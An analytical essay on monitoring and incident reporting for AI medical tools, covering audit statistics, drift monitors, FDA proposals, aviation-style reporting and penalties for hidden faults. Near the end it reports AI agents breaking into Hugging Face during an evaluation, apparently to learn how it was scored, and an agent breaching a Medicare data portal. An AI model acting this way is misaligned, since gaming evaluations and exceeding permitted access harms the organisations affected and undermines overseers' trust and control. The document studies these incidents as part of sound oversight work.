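The calculation also assumes that the old error rate is known. If the only evidence for it were an earlier audit that found 9 errors in 18,000 notes, the expected number of errors in that many notes could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17. Finding 18 the next time would then be suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the rate had risen. The developer can get a firmer baseline by auditing more notes before the update, or by running both versions on the same recordings.

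### Checking more than once

Regulators would want to check more than once, but every extra check is another chance for a false alarm. If auditors drew a fresh sample of 18,000 notes every month and kept the alarm threshold at 15, they would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the tool never changed.

Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence each time. A common one, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, is the method that produced the fewest false alarms in the pelvic mesh study. For rare events it uses the log-likelihood ratio:

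**LLR = μ − c + c ln(c/μ)**

Here c is the number of errors observed so far and μ is the number expected if nothing has changed. The formula compares how well two expected numbers of errors, c and μ, fit the observed count. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, the chance of seeing c errors when λ are expected is e^(−λ)λ^c ÷ c!. The LLR is the logarithm of that chance when λ = c, which fits best, minus its logarithm when λ = μ. If c is no higher than μ, analysts set the LLR to zero because they are looking only for increases.

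For the single audit, 15 errors against 9 expected gives an LLR of 9 − 15 + 15 ln(15/9), or about 1.7. If the auditors instead spread the same 18,000 notes over a year and test the running total every quarter, they can keep the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5% by raising an alarm only when the LLR reaches 2.4.

| Notes checked so far | Errors expected at the old rate | Errors needed for an alarm | LLR at that number |
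|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 2.25 | 7 | 3.2 |
| 9,000 | 4.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 13,500 | 6.75 | 14 | 3.0 |
| 18,000 | 9 | 17 | 2.8 |

If the error rate had doubled before the year began, the stricter threshold would reduce the chance of detecting it by the end of the year to 68%, from 79% with a single test. In return, there would be a 43% chance of an alarm within six months. Auditing more notes would raise both chances.

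### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, which makes health record software, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a thorough test.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and used patients' records to identify the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis.

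Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.63, well below the developer's figures, which went as high as 0.83. At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues tested, it:

- flagged 18% of all stays
- missed 67% of the sepsis cases
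- was right in 12% of the stays it flagged
- flagged only 183 sepsis patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all the cases

Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. The study also covered only one health system. Even so, incident reports seem unlikely to have revealed the failure. When the model missed a case, no alert appeared, so doctors had nothing to complain about, and a false alarm was one of many irrelevant alerts they saw that day. Researchers found the failure only by comparing the model's scores with what had happened to thousands of patients.

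### When an alert changes the outcome

Checking predictions against outcomes is harder if people act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have an 80% chance of getting worse, and alerts their doctors. Without treatment, about 80 would get worse. If the doctors treat all 100 and the treatment prevents half of those cases, about 40 will. Someone who compares the model's scores with the outcomes will conclude that it exaggerates risk, although the scores were right and the alerts worked. If the developer then retrains the model on these outcomes, the new version will give such patients lower scores, and they may go untreated.

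The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and a model that uses those orders as input may be detecting the doctor's suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this for Epic's model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

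One remedy is to run the model silently for a time, so that its predictions can't affect treatment. This only tests the model before release or at sites that aren't yet using it. Another remedy is to withhold a small share of alerts at random and compare the patients whose alerts were withheld with those whose alerts were shown. This is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help.

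The note-drafting tool doesn't have this problem, because what the doctor said doesn't depend on what happens later. But the auditor has to use the recording rather than the signed note, since the note will contain the same wrong dose as the draft whenever the doctor missed the error.

### Drift monitors

Recordings and outcomes take time to check, so developers often monitor something easier, such as drift. A drift monitor compares current inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period and raises an alert if they differ too much. It doesn't need ground truth, the correct answer to check an output against.

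One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), comes from credit scoring. The analyst sorts cases into categories and compares the share in each category before (p) and now (q):

**PSI = sum over all categories of (q − p) × ln(q/p)**

Suppose telephone consultations rise from 10% to 20% of the visits that the note-drafting tool handles. The PSI is 0.1 × ln(2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08. By convention, a value below 0.1 indicates a minor shift and a value above 0.25 calls for investigation. These cut-offs have no particular connection with accuracy. The tool might remain accurate after a large increase in telephone calls but become much less accurate after a small increase in recordings from poor microphones.

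Drift monitors can work well when the change is large. In the weeks after 24 American hospitals admitted their first COVID-19 patients, the share of patients who set off Epic's sepsis alerts each day rose from 9% to 21%. Anyone counting alerts would have noticed, and the change was a good reason to check whether the model could still distinguish sepsis from COVID-19. Alert counts alone couldn't show this, because sicker patients should set off more alerts.

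A monitor based on PSI would miss smaller changes. The invented update leaves the inputs unchanged, so their PSI is zero, and it barely changes the outputs. If 2% of correct notes contain a dose of 50 milligrams and all the additional errors are "50", the share of notes with that dose rises from 2% to 2.05%, which gives a PSI of about 0.00001. The monitor would also miss the switch to a more concentrated medicine, which changes neither what the doctors say nor what the tool writes.

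### What developers can learn from their logs

Developers also have a record of nearly every use of their systems, which device makers have mostly lacked. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses a language model to summarise conversations with Claude, groups similar ones and shows analysts only the groups. It can reveal uses that nobody thought to search for, such as a network of accounts producing spam. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate from its own logs that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.

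That figure has a denominator, which no collection of news stories could provide. But it measures only how often a kind of conversation occurs. To find out how often the model responded badly, someone has to judge the responses. OpenAI asked clinicians to judge them, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

For the note-drafting tool, the most useful log is probably the list of edits that doctors make before signing. If doctors correct 30% of the wrong doses, the update will raise the number of corrections from 1,500 to 3,000 a year, far more than the 45 reports the developer might expect. But doctors also change correct doses, for example after reconsidering the treatment. If they do this 50,000 times a year, total dose edits will rise only from about 990 to 1,020 a week. The developer would need about two months of data to have a good chance of detecting this 3% rise, which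 could easily have another cause, such as a new group of hospitals. As with reports, corrections wouldn't rise if doctors also became half as alert.

A second AI model could check the drafts directly. Suppose it compares every draft with the recording and flags 90% of the wrong doses, along with 1% of the correct ones. Because errors are so rare, most flags will still be false alarms:

| | Before the update | After the update |
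|---|---|---|
| Flagged drafts that contain a wrong dose | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| Wrong doses found by people who check 500 flagged drafts | About 22 | About 41 |

People would therefore learn more from 500 flagged drafts than from 18,000 random ones, if the second model performs this well and continues to do so. The main danger is that both models make the same mistakes. If both mistake "fifteen" for "fifty", the error is not flagged for human review. Auditors would still need to check some unflagged drafts against the recording.

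Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring AI devices to market, has argued for such a system since 2024. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposal to the FDA for a nightly test in which one model creates test cases, another supplies the right answers, and software compares them with the device's output. The test was meant to catch drift as it happened, so that the FDA could accept less evidence before sale. A separate document by the same author, published a month earlier, asked the FDA whether repeating a test every night was enough to detect a cloud supplier changing its model without notice. Nightly tests would be good at revealing a changed model, but they could miss drift if the synthetic cases didn't keep up with what happens in hospitals.

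### What the FDA has proposed

The FDA has so far sought comment on monitoring AI devices rather than setting new rules. Its request of 30 September 2025 covered performance metrics, monitoring tools, data sources and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA followed this with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Several of its 26 questions are about what should happen after a device goes on sale. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the three kinds of monitoring the FDA is considering. Each would catch different problems with the note-drafting tool.

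| Type of monitoring | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a benchmark, with pass marks set in advance | The faulty update | A change at the hospitals, such as a more concentrated medicine |
| Clinicians' review of a sample of real inputs and outputs | Any large enough rise in errors, whatever the cause | Errors that the inputs don't reveal, such as a symptom that an interpreter left out |
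| Monitoring for drift | New accents or a different mix of patients | The faulty update |

The size and content of the benchmark affect how well it can detect the change. With 1,000 ordinary recordings, the tool would make an average of half an error before the update and one error after it, so the benchmark would be almost useless. With 1,000 recordings chosen because the dose is hard to hear, the tool might make 60 errors before and 120 after, and the difference would be obvious. But to choose those recordings, somebody has to know in advance that misheard doses are a problem.

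The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale tests one frozen version on one group of patients and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues as the product and its patients change. Innolitics sells help with this kind of work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about frozen versions is good.

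The argument against the trade is that monitoring finds errors after patients have been exposed to them. At the doubled rate, the note-drafting tool would write 5,000 wrong doses in six months, enough to seriously injure about ten people on the earlier assumptions. By then, the quarterly audit would have had only a 43% chance of raising an alarm. Shadow deployment, in which the device runs on real cases without affecting care, could use the same number of notes and would expose no patients to the errors. The FDA already includes it among its options for testing before sale.

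The FDA also may not go through with the idea. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the agency has previously offered to let later data make up for gaps in earlier evidence but, in her experience, has been reluctant to do so. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA leaves that question open and makes clear that the paper isn't even draft guidance.

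Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal policy could take months or years. The law firm bases this on the FDA's earlier work on AI, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and produced key guidance only several years later. Covington also notes that the FDA's new paper would match the amount of evidence to a device's risk but doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would need.

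The FDA also asks how the maker of a device built on another company's model should detect that the supplier has changed the model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It suggests a voluntary file in which model developers could give the agency confidential information, including commitments to announce updates. Innolitics notes that the FDA asks what would make such a file useful, since developers have little incentive to disclose anything.

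The FDA has hired ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management reported in November 2026 that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable, budget or names of participants. ECRI has also begun to receive reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before they install a tool, who has the authority to switch it off. The delay over the ASR hip raises the same question.

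### Objections over cost

The 2025 request drew more than 100 comments and the 2026 paper more than 500, according to MedTech Dive and RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters disagreed mainly about who should do the monitoring and which products it should cover. Few opposed monitoring itself.

Hospitals want developers to monitor how AI devices perform in use. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that hospitals can't easily find flaws in systems whose workings they can't inspect. It adds that rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients may lack the staff to monitor AI tools, and that many of these hospitals have not adopted them for this reason. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to be responsible for monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports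 that provider groups repeated the demand in October 2026, arguing that the companies that make generative AI tools are best equipped to evaluate them.

This is reasonable for the note-drafting tool. The developer could pay reviewers to check all 18,000 notes, and a hospital would only have to let it keep 45 recordings. It is less reasonable for a sepsis model, because only the hospital knows which patients developed sepsis. A developer could pay to have those patients identified, but it would still need the hospital's records and some of the hospital staff's time.

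Industry groups object to new requirements. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, told the FDA that existing quality management rules provide for surveillance after sale and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) listed the relevant duties, including monitoring feedback, handling complaints and dealing with defective products, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already study device logs.

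They may be right that the FDA doesn't need a separate framework, since it could ask for audits under its existing rules. But complaints and feedback depend on users noticing a problem, and users often miss one when the output looks plausible. A general duty to monitor also doesn't oblige a company to check outputs against the right answer. The technology trade group CTA concedes that few established protocols exist for who should monitor generative AI tools and how, though it too wants the FDA to avoid burdensome mandates.

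### Objections over scope

MDMA also suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may carry less risk and need no monitoring after sale. A locked model is easier to test and won't learn something harmful in use. But its accuracy can still fall when patients or practices change, and the surge in sepsis alerts during the pandemic didn't require any change to the model.

The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to exempt administrative tools and software that supports clinicians' decisions from monitoring. It argues that hospitals often build decision support for a temporary problem, so monitoring it could cost more than it is worth. The exemption depends on clinicians reviewing each recommendation independently, but the experiments on AI drafts and automation bias suggest that clinicians miss many errors in such reviews.

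In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports matching requirements to risk but fears that a grid of risk categories would create sudden jumps in requirements. A company might then design its product to stay just inside a category with lighter requirements. The Chamber also wants the FDA to decide whether a piece of software is a device before assessing its risk.

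The note-drafting tool could escape monitoring at that first step if a company described it as administrative software, even though a wrong dose in a note can end up in a prescription. Crowell & Moring advises companies whose documentation tools also generate clinical content to reconsider whether those tools fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, but Covington points out that the discussion paper doesn't explain which functions count as devices.

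Patients asked for monitoring to cover more than serious injuries. Andrea Downing, co-founder of a patients' rights group called the Light Collective, told the FDA that AI errors can lead to extra appointments, extra tests and distress, which traditional metrics rarely capture. An audit of drug doses would miss them too, because auditors check only the dose.

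## Who should report, and with what protection

Audits find only the kinds of failure that someone thought to check for, so a regulator needs people to report the rest. This raises the questions of who must report, who may report, and what happens to people after they do.

Who should report, and with what protection, depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They distinguish learning, or using past incidents to prevent new ones, from accountability, or making someone answer for harm. Few systems manage both, because the two aims often call for opposite rules. A doctor who approved the wrong dose will describe the mistake more frankly if nobody can punish them, but a regulator that promises never to punish anyone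 can't deal with a company that hides injuries. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems for the two aims, whereas the FDA uses device reports for both.

### Mandatory, voluntary or both

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents, companies and professionals could report others voluntarily, and the public would have its own channel. All reports would go to a body independent of the companies. A single national framework would set minimum requirements, which each agency could adapt to its own sector.

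Dixon and Frase's main evidence for making some reports compulsory comes from New York, where hospitals had to report adverse events to the state. The state recorded 11,028 events between 1998 and 2003. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and made reporting voluntary, received 176 reports from New York over a similar period. This comparison exaggerates the effect of compulsory reporting, because the Joint Commission wanted reports only of deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, while New York also collected less serious complications. Dixon and Frase add that operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003 after New York used its data to write new surgical protocols, but a fall of that size could easily be due to chance.

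Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. The study found that the laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. The study measured complaints from consumers rather than reports from companies, so it suggests that a duty to report can make companies more careful.

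Yet some voluntary systems receive reports of nearly all incidents. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hears of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, although American airlines and pilots don't have to report them. American hospitals had to report deaths involving devices in the 1990s, but may have failed to report about five in six. A wrong dose in a signed note is easier to overlook than a bird strike, and the doctor who signed it may be blamed, whereas a bird strike is rarely the pilot's fault.

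Supporters of compulsory reporting disagree about what it should cover. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, would start with a narrow list of severe events and leave the rest voluntary, for the same reason as the Californian proposal. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, would make near misses compulsory too and leave only hazards (unsafe conditions that haven't yet led to an event) voluntary.

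For the note-drafting tool after its update, the narrow rule would cover about 20 serious injuries a year, and the wider rule would also cover most of the 10,000 wrong doses. The wider rule is more useful for early warning, but only if the developer can group similar errors in one report, as British device makers can.

Dixon and Frase also list what a compulsory report should contain. The table applies their list to a wrong dose that a pharmacist stopped.

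| Component | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss | Near miss |
| Type of harm | Physical, psychological, financial, reputational or environmental harm, or harm to rights or the public interest | Physical |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical and other causes | Misheard speech and a hurried review |
| Severity | Level, duration and frequency of harm, who bears it, how many people were exposed, whether they had a choice, and whether anyone can put it right | Potentially fatal, with patients at 400 hospitals exposed |
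| Technical information | Documents that describe the system, the model and its data | The developer's description of the model |
| Context | Purpose, sector, dates, place, reporter and existing safeguards | A clinic visit on 5 March, with a doctor's review |
| People and organisations | Those who made or used the system, and those it affected | Developer, hospital, doctor and patient |
| Response | What anyone did about it | The developer withdraws the update |
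| Ethical impact | An assessment using an international framework | Whether some groups of patients face more errors |

A hospital couldn't fill in all of this within days. Dixon and Frase accept that some answers would need an investigation, and suggest a shorter form for the public, describing the incident, the system and the circumstances. The technical documents are a more serious weakness, because they describe a model in general and wouldn't show which version wrote a particular draft.

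### Who can see the failure

The people around an AI tool each see part of what it does. For the note-drafting tool:

| Who | What they can see | What they often can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Drafts, edits and model changes at all 400 hospitals | What the doctor meant, and what happened to the patient |
| Hospital | Prescriptions, test results and later illness | Whether other hospitals have the same problem |
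| Doctor | What the patient and doctor said | Errors the doctor has overlooked |
| Pharmacist | A dose that looks unusual | That an AI tool drafted the note |
| Patient | What the doctor told them, what they took and how they felt | The note itself, and who or what wrote it |

The developer should have the main duty to report, since it has the widest view and is the only one that can fix the model. But a developer has reasons not to look hard for failures, and device makers already decide which complaints count as reportable. Reports from a second group provide a check on the developer. In the FAA's wildlife strike data, air traffic staff contributed 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had filed.

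The law requires only some deployers to report. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to inform both the provider and the authorities of a serious incident. American device rules require hospitals to report but exempt physicians' offices. If the note-drafting tool were a medical device and a family doctor used it, only the manufacturer would have to report an injury, and only after hearing about it.

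Regulators might get more reports from users if people could report problems inside the product. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency, according to Wei and Heim. A button beside the draft note would probably collect far more reports than a form on the FDA's website. China already requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. But reports could stop at the company, as many did in the 1980s. A rule could prevent this by requiring developers to pass on serious reports and publish a count of the rest.

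Patients have sometimes noticed device harms that professionals discounted. In Britain, the Cumberlege review, *First Do No Harm* (2020), heard from many women with pelvic mesh whose doctors had dismissed their pain. A surgeon may never see a patient whose pain begins months after the operation, so the patient can be the first person able to report it. Patients often can't tell what caused their symptoms, though. Their reports can also be wrong or incomplete, as with the two deaths that relatives reported to DarioHealth, so someone has to follow up, which costs money. Reporting systems should still accept patients' reports, but label them clearly.

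Professionals also need somewhere to report other than the company or the regulator. Health Data Management reported that ECRI has extended its network for reporting device problems to AI. Hospitals already know the network, and ECRI can't fine them. The network could also collect reports about tools that fall outside the FDA's definition of a device. But its reports will be of limited use to regulators unless ECRI passes them on, and independent monitoring organisations failed to do this in the GAO's hospital survey.

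### How aviation protects reporters

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots.

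The FAA responded by paying NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report to it, whether or not anyone was in danger.

The system protects reporters in two ways. First, the FAA limits penalties. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

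- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it

Second, NASA removes the reporter's identity. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. Removing the name at this stage is better than full anonymity, because analysts can't question an anonymous reporter. According to NASA, the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

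Reports have risen from about 400 a month at first to more than 10,000 in a typical month now, and the total has passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, a quieter month, the system received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. It issued 36 alerts to organisations that could act on them, or about one for every 250 reports. NASA can't order changes, but after one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could mistake for part of a taxiway.

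These figures show that the system attracts reports and that some lead to repairs. They don't show how many accidents it has prevented. They also don't show how often any type of mistake happens, because pilots choose what to report, and those who fear a penalty have an extra reason to file.

A railway version has done much worse. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the design and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral operator evidently weren't enough to make companies join and stay. Wei and Heim credit part of the aviation system's success to the FAA involving the industry early. They doubt the model would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical information, and have almost no unions to help run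 such a scheme. A close partnership with the regulator could also give a few large developers too much influence over it.

Another difference is that a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude usually finds out, often from a controller. The pilot could lose their certificate, so they have a strong reason to accept an offer of protection. A doctor who has overlooked a wrong dose doesn't know there is anything to report. Under the earlier assumptions about the note-drafting tool, more than 95% of the wrong doses would go unreported even if people reported ten times as large a share of the errors they recognise.

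### Protection in American hospitals

In 2005 Congress passed a law that protects the information hospitals share about errors, whereas the FAA's policy protects the pilot from a penalty. Hospitals can share this information with patient safety organisations, which the government lists but doesn't run. Courts generally can't use material that a hospital prepares for one of these organisations, but they can still use the patient's own medical record.

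| | Aviation reporting system | Patient safety organisations | FDA device reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA | One of dozens of organisations, chosen by the hospital | The regulator, often through the manufacturer |
| Protection | No penalty for most honest mistakes, and NASA removes names | Courts generally can't use the material | Private lawsuits generally can't use reports from hospitals or doctors |
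| What the public sees | Selected reports without names | Combined figures | Most reports, with the product's name |

Hospital participation in patient safety organisations is reasonably good. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations*, a 2019 review by the health department's inspector general, found that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with one, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. Dixon and Frase suggest much lower participation, citing 103 registered providers against 6,129 hospitals, but the 103 appears to count the organisations that receive reports rather than participating hospitals.

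The programme has been less successful at combining what hospitals learn. HHS OIG found that 31 of the 74 organisations couldn't contribute to the national database in 2019 because they didn't use its standard formats. A later HHS OIG review, *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, found that some hospitals still hesitated to share data because they weren't sure the legal protection would hold. It also found that the organisations and hospitals hadn't worked meaningfully with patients and families.

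There is also no good evidence that the programme has made patients safer. HHS OIG estimated that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital suffered harm in 2008, just before the programme began listing organisations, and 25% in 2018. There was no comparison group, so these estimates can't show what would have happened without the programme, but they rule out a dramatic improvement.

Device reporting gives another reason not to expect too much from legal protection. Since 1990, federal law has generally barred private litigants from using a hospital's or doctor's device report as evidence, unless the reporter knew it was false. Hospitals still sent the FDA far fewer reports than Congress expected. Some probably didn't know about the protection, just as many didn't know about the duty to report. The protection also didn't stop patients from suing over the injury itself.

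Even so, protection seems worth offering to doctors who report errors in AI drafts, because it has little downside and removes one obvious reason not to report. The FDA couldn't copy the FAA's offer on its own, because it doesn't license doctors and can't prevent patients from suing them. Legislators would have to decide how far the protection should go. They could exclude deliberate violations and crimes, as the aviation policy does.

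Companies are a harder case. Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they had been wilfully negligent. This could encourage a developer to look for errors it would otherwise prefer not to find. But if a developer could report a fault and then leave it in place without penalty, reporting would protect the company more than patients. The protection should therefore cover reporting a fault, but not failing to fix it afterwards.

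### Whether to publish reports

Much of the evidence about device reports exists because the FDA publishes them. Alemzadeh and colleagues could study surgical robots, and Reuters could investigate the TruDi system, without asking the manufacturers for data. In drug safety, Gailmard and colleagues give the example of RADAR, a network of academic researchers that has worked on adverse drug reactions since 1998. It found harms from cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine surveillance had missed, and its findings led to label changes.

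Keeping reports secret can hide a large number of problems from the public. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 through the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme, outside the public database. The FDA then closed the programme and released the old data.

Publishing reports has drawbacks too. Companies and professionals may report less if they expect bad publicity, and a company that reports diligently can look worse than a rival that reports nothing. Wei and Heim also warn that details of a security weakness could help attackers, which is a good reason not to publish them until the developer has fixed the weakness.

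Regulators can reduce the first problem by hiding the reporter's identity and naming the product. NASA removes the names of companies as well as people, which works for a hazard that every airline faces, such as a confusing runway, but would work badly for AI. If 30 hospitals reported wrong doses and the public version left out the product and model version, other hospitals couldn't tell whether they were using the same tool, and outside researchers couldn't tell whether several products shared a faulty model. The second problem is harder to solve, but publishing usage figures next to the reports would help.

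### When companies don't report

The FDA usually responds to missing reports with inspection findings and warning letters. Criminal cases are rare and slow. In 2003, a subsidiary of Guidant pleaded guilty to hiding thousands of malfunctions in a device for repairing the aorta, including 12 linked to deaths, and the company paid $92.4 million. The FDA learned of the problem through an anonymous letter from employees. In 2018, Olympus pleaded guilty to charges based on missing reports about infections from its duodenoscopes in 2012 and 2013, and agreed to pay $85 million.

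The law also limits civil fines. The FDA can seek them for a failure to report only if the company departed from the rules significantly or knowingly, or put public health at risk. Congress set the maximum at $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustments for inflation.

In the best-known recent case, Philips sold breathing machines with sound-reducing foam that could crumble into the air patients inhaled. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, Philips received more than 3,700 complaints about the foam over 11 years and withheld most of them from the FDA. The company said it had assessed complaints case by case. It recalled millions of machines in June 2021.

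| Period | Reports to the FDA about the foam |
|---|---|
| 2011 to April 2021 | 30 |
| April 2021 to September 2023 | More than 116,000, including 561 that mentioned a death |

The second figure doesn't show that the foam caused 561 deaths, because the recall prompted many people to report. The first is more revealing, because patients and suppliers had seen black particles and complained to the company, but their reports went no further. The problem was neither hidden nor hard to recognise. In April 2024, nearly three years after the recall, Philips agreed to a court order that restricted its sales of new machines in the United States until it met the FDA's requirements.

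An AI developer could make the same choice with much less risk of discovery, because its errors leave no physical evidence like the black particles in a tube. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A large fine for hiding a known error may deter a company like Philips, but it gives an AI developer another reason not to look for errors. A regulator can avoid this by also penalising companies that fail to check, and by being more lenient about errors that a company finds and promptly reports.

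The Guidant case suggests that employees who report violations can make the threat of penalties more credible. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, and SB 53 protects some employees who disclose serious risks. Such protection is particularly important for AI because the evidence is often in logs that only the developer's staff can read.

### Investigation from outside

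Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which finds the causes of transport accidents and recommends changes but can't require them. Wei and Heim think this lack of regulatory power helps, because companies cooperate more readily with investigators who can't punish them.

An investigator would be most useful where the developer's explanation is the only one available, as when HeartFlow concluded that an analyst was to blame for a missed heart problem. No agency could investigate thousands of wrong doses one by one, but it could examine a few in detail and check whether the developer's classifications were right.

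Something like this happened in 2026 without an agency. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August, concluding that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Outsiders can therefore reach useful conclusions within weeks if they have access. But METR has no legal power to demand records, so a developer with more to hide could refuse to provide them.

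### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Other developers can learn from these cases. But when a company chooses which cases to publish, outsiders can't tell whether 19 is nearly all of them or a small fraction, and a developer that published nothing might look safer.

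An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". For at least two months, the people responsible for the portal couldn't check what had happened or warn anyone. Most reporting rules set a deadline for telling a regulator, but this case suggests that developers should also have a deadline for telling the organisation affected.

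It is too early to judge whether the new legal channels will do better. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from frontier developers and the public under SB 53, but its first annual summary isn't due until 2027. In the EU, only providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report so far. The European Commission has issued a template for their reports, but the AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish them.

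California's summary will combine the incidents and remove identifying details. The law also exempts individual reports from public records requests. This may encourage developers to report candidly, but researchers won't be able to compare products or check how a company classified an event, as they have done with MAUDE.

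## What records and checks AI surveillance needs

Even if regulators published every report about AI products, researchers couldn't tell whether a product with many reports was dangerous or just widely used. They would also need to know how often people used each version, when the product changed, and what it produced on the day of each error. Developers and hospitals hold this information, but few rules require them to keep or share it.

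### Usage figures by version

The simplest useful record is a monthly count of how often people use each version of a product. Suppose the developer of the note-drafting tool gives its faulty update to only a fifth of the hospitals. On the earlier assumptions about reporting, a year's figures would look like this:

| Version | Reports of wrong doses | Notes | Reports per million notes |
|---|---|---|---|
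| Old | 18 | 8 million | 2.25 |
| New | 9 | 2 million | 4.5 |

The reports alone would make the old version look less accurate. Adjusting for usage makes the new version look less accurate, but if the two were equally accurate, the new version would still get nine or more of the 27 reports about 7% of the time. This evidence is strong enough to justify auditing the new version but not withdrawing it.

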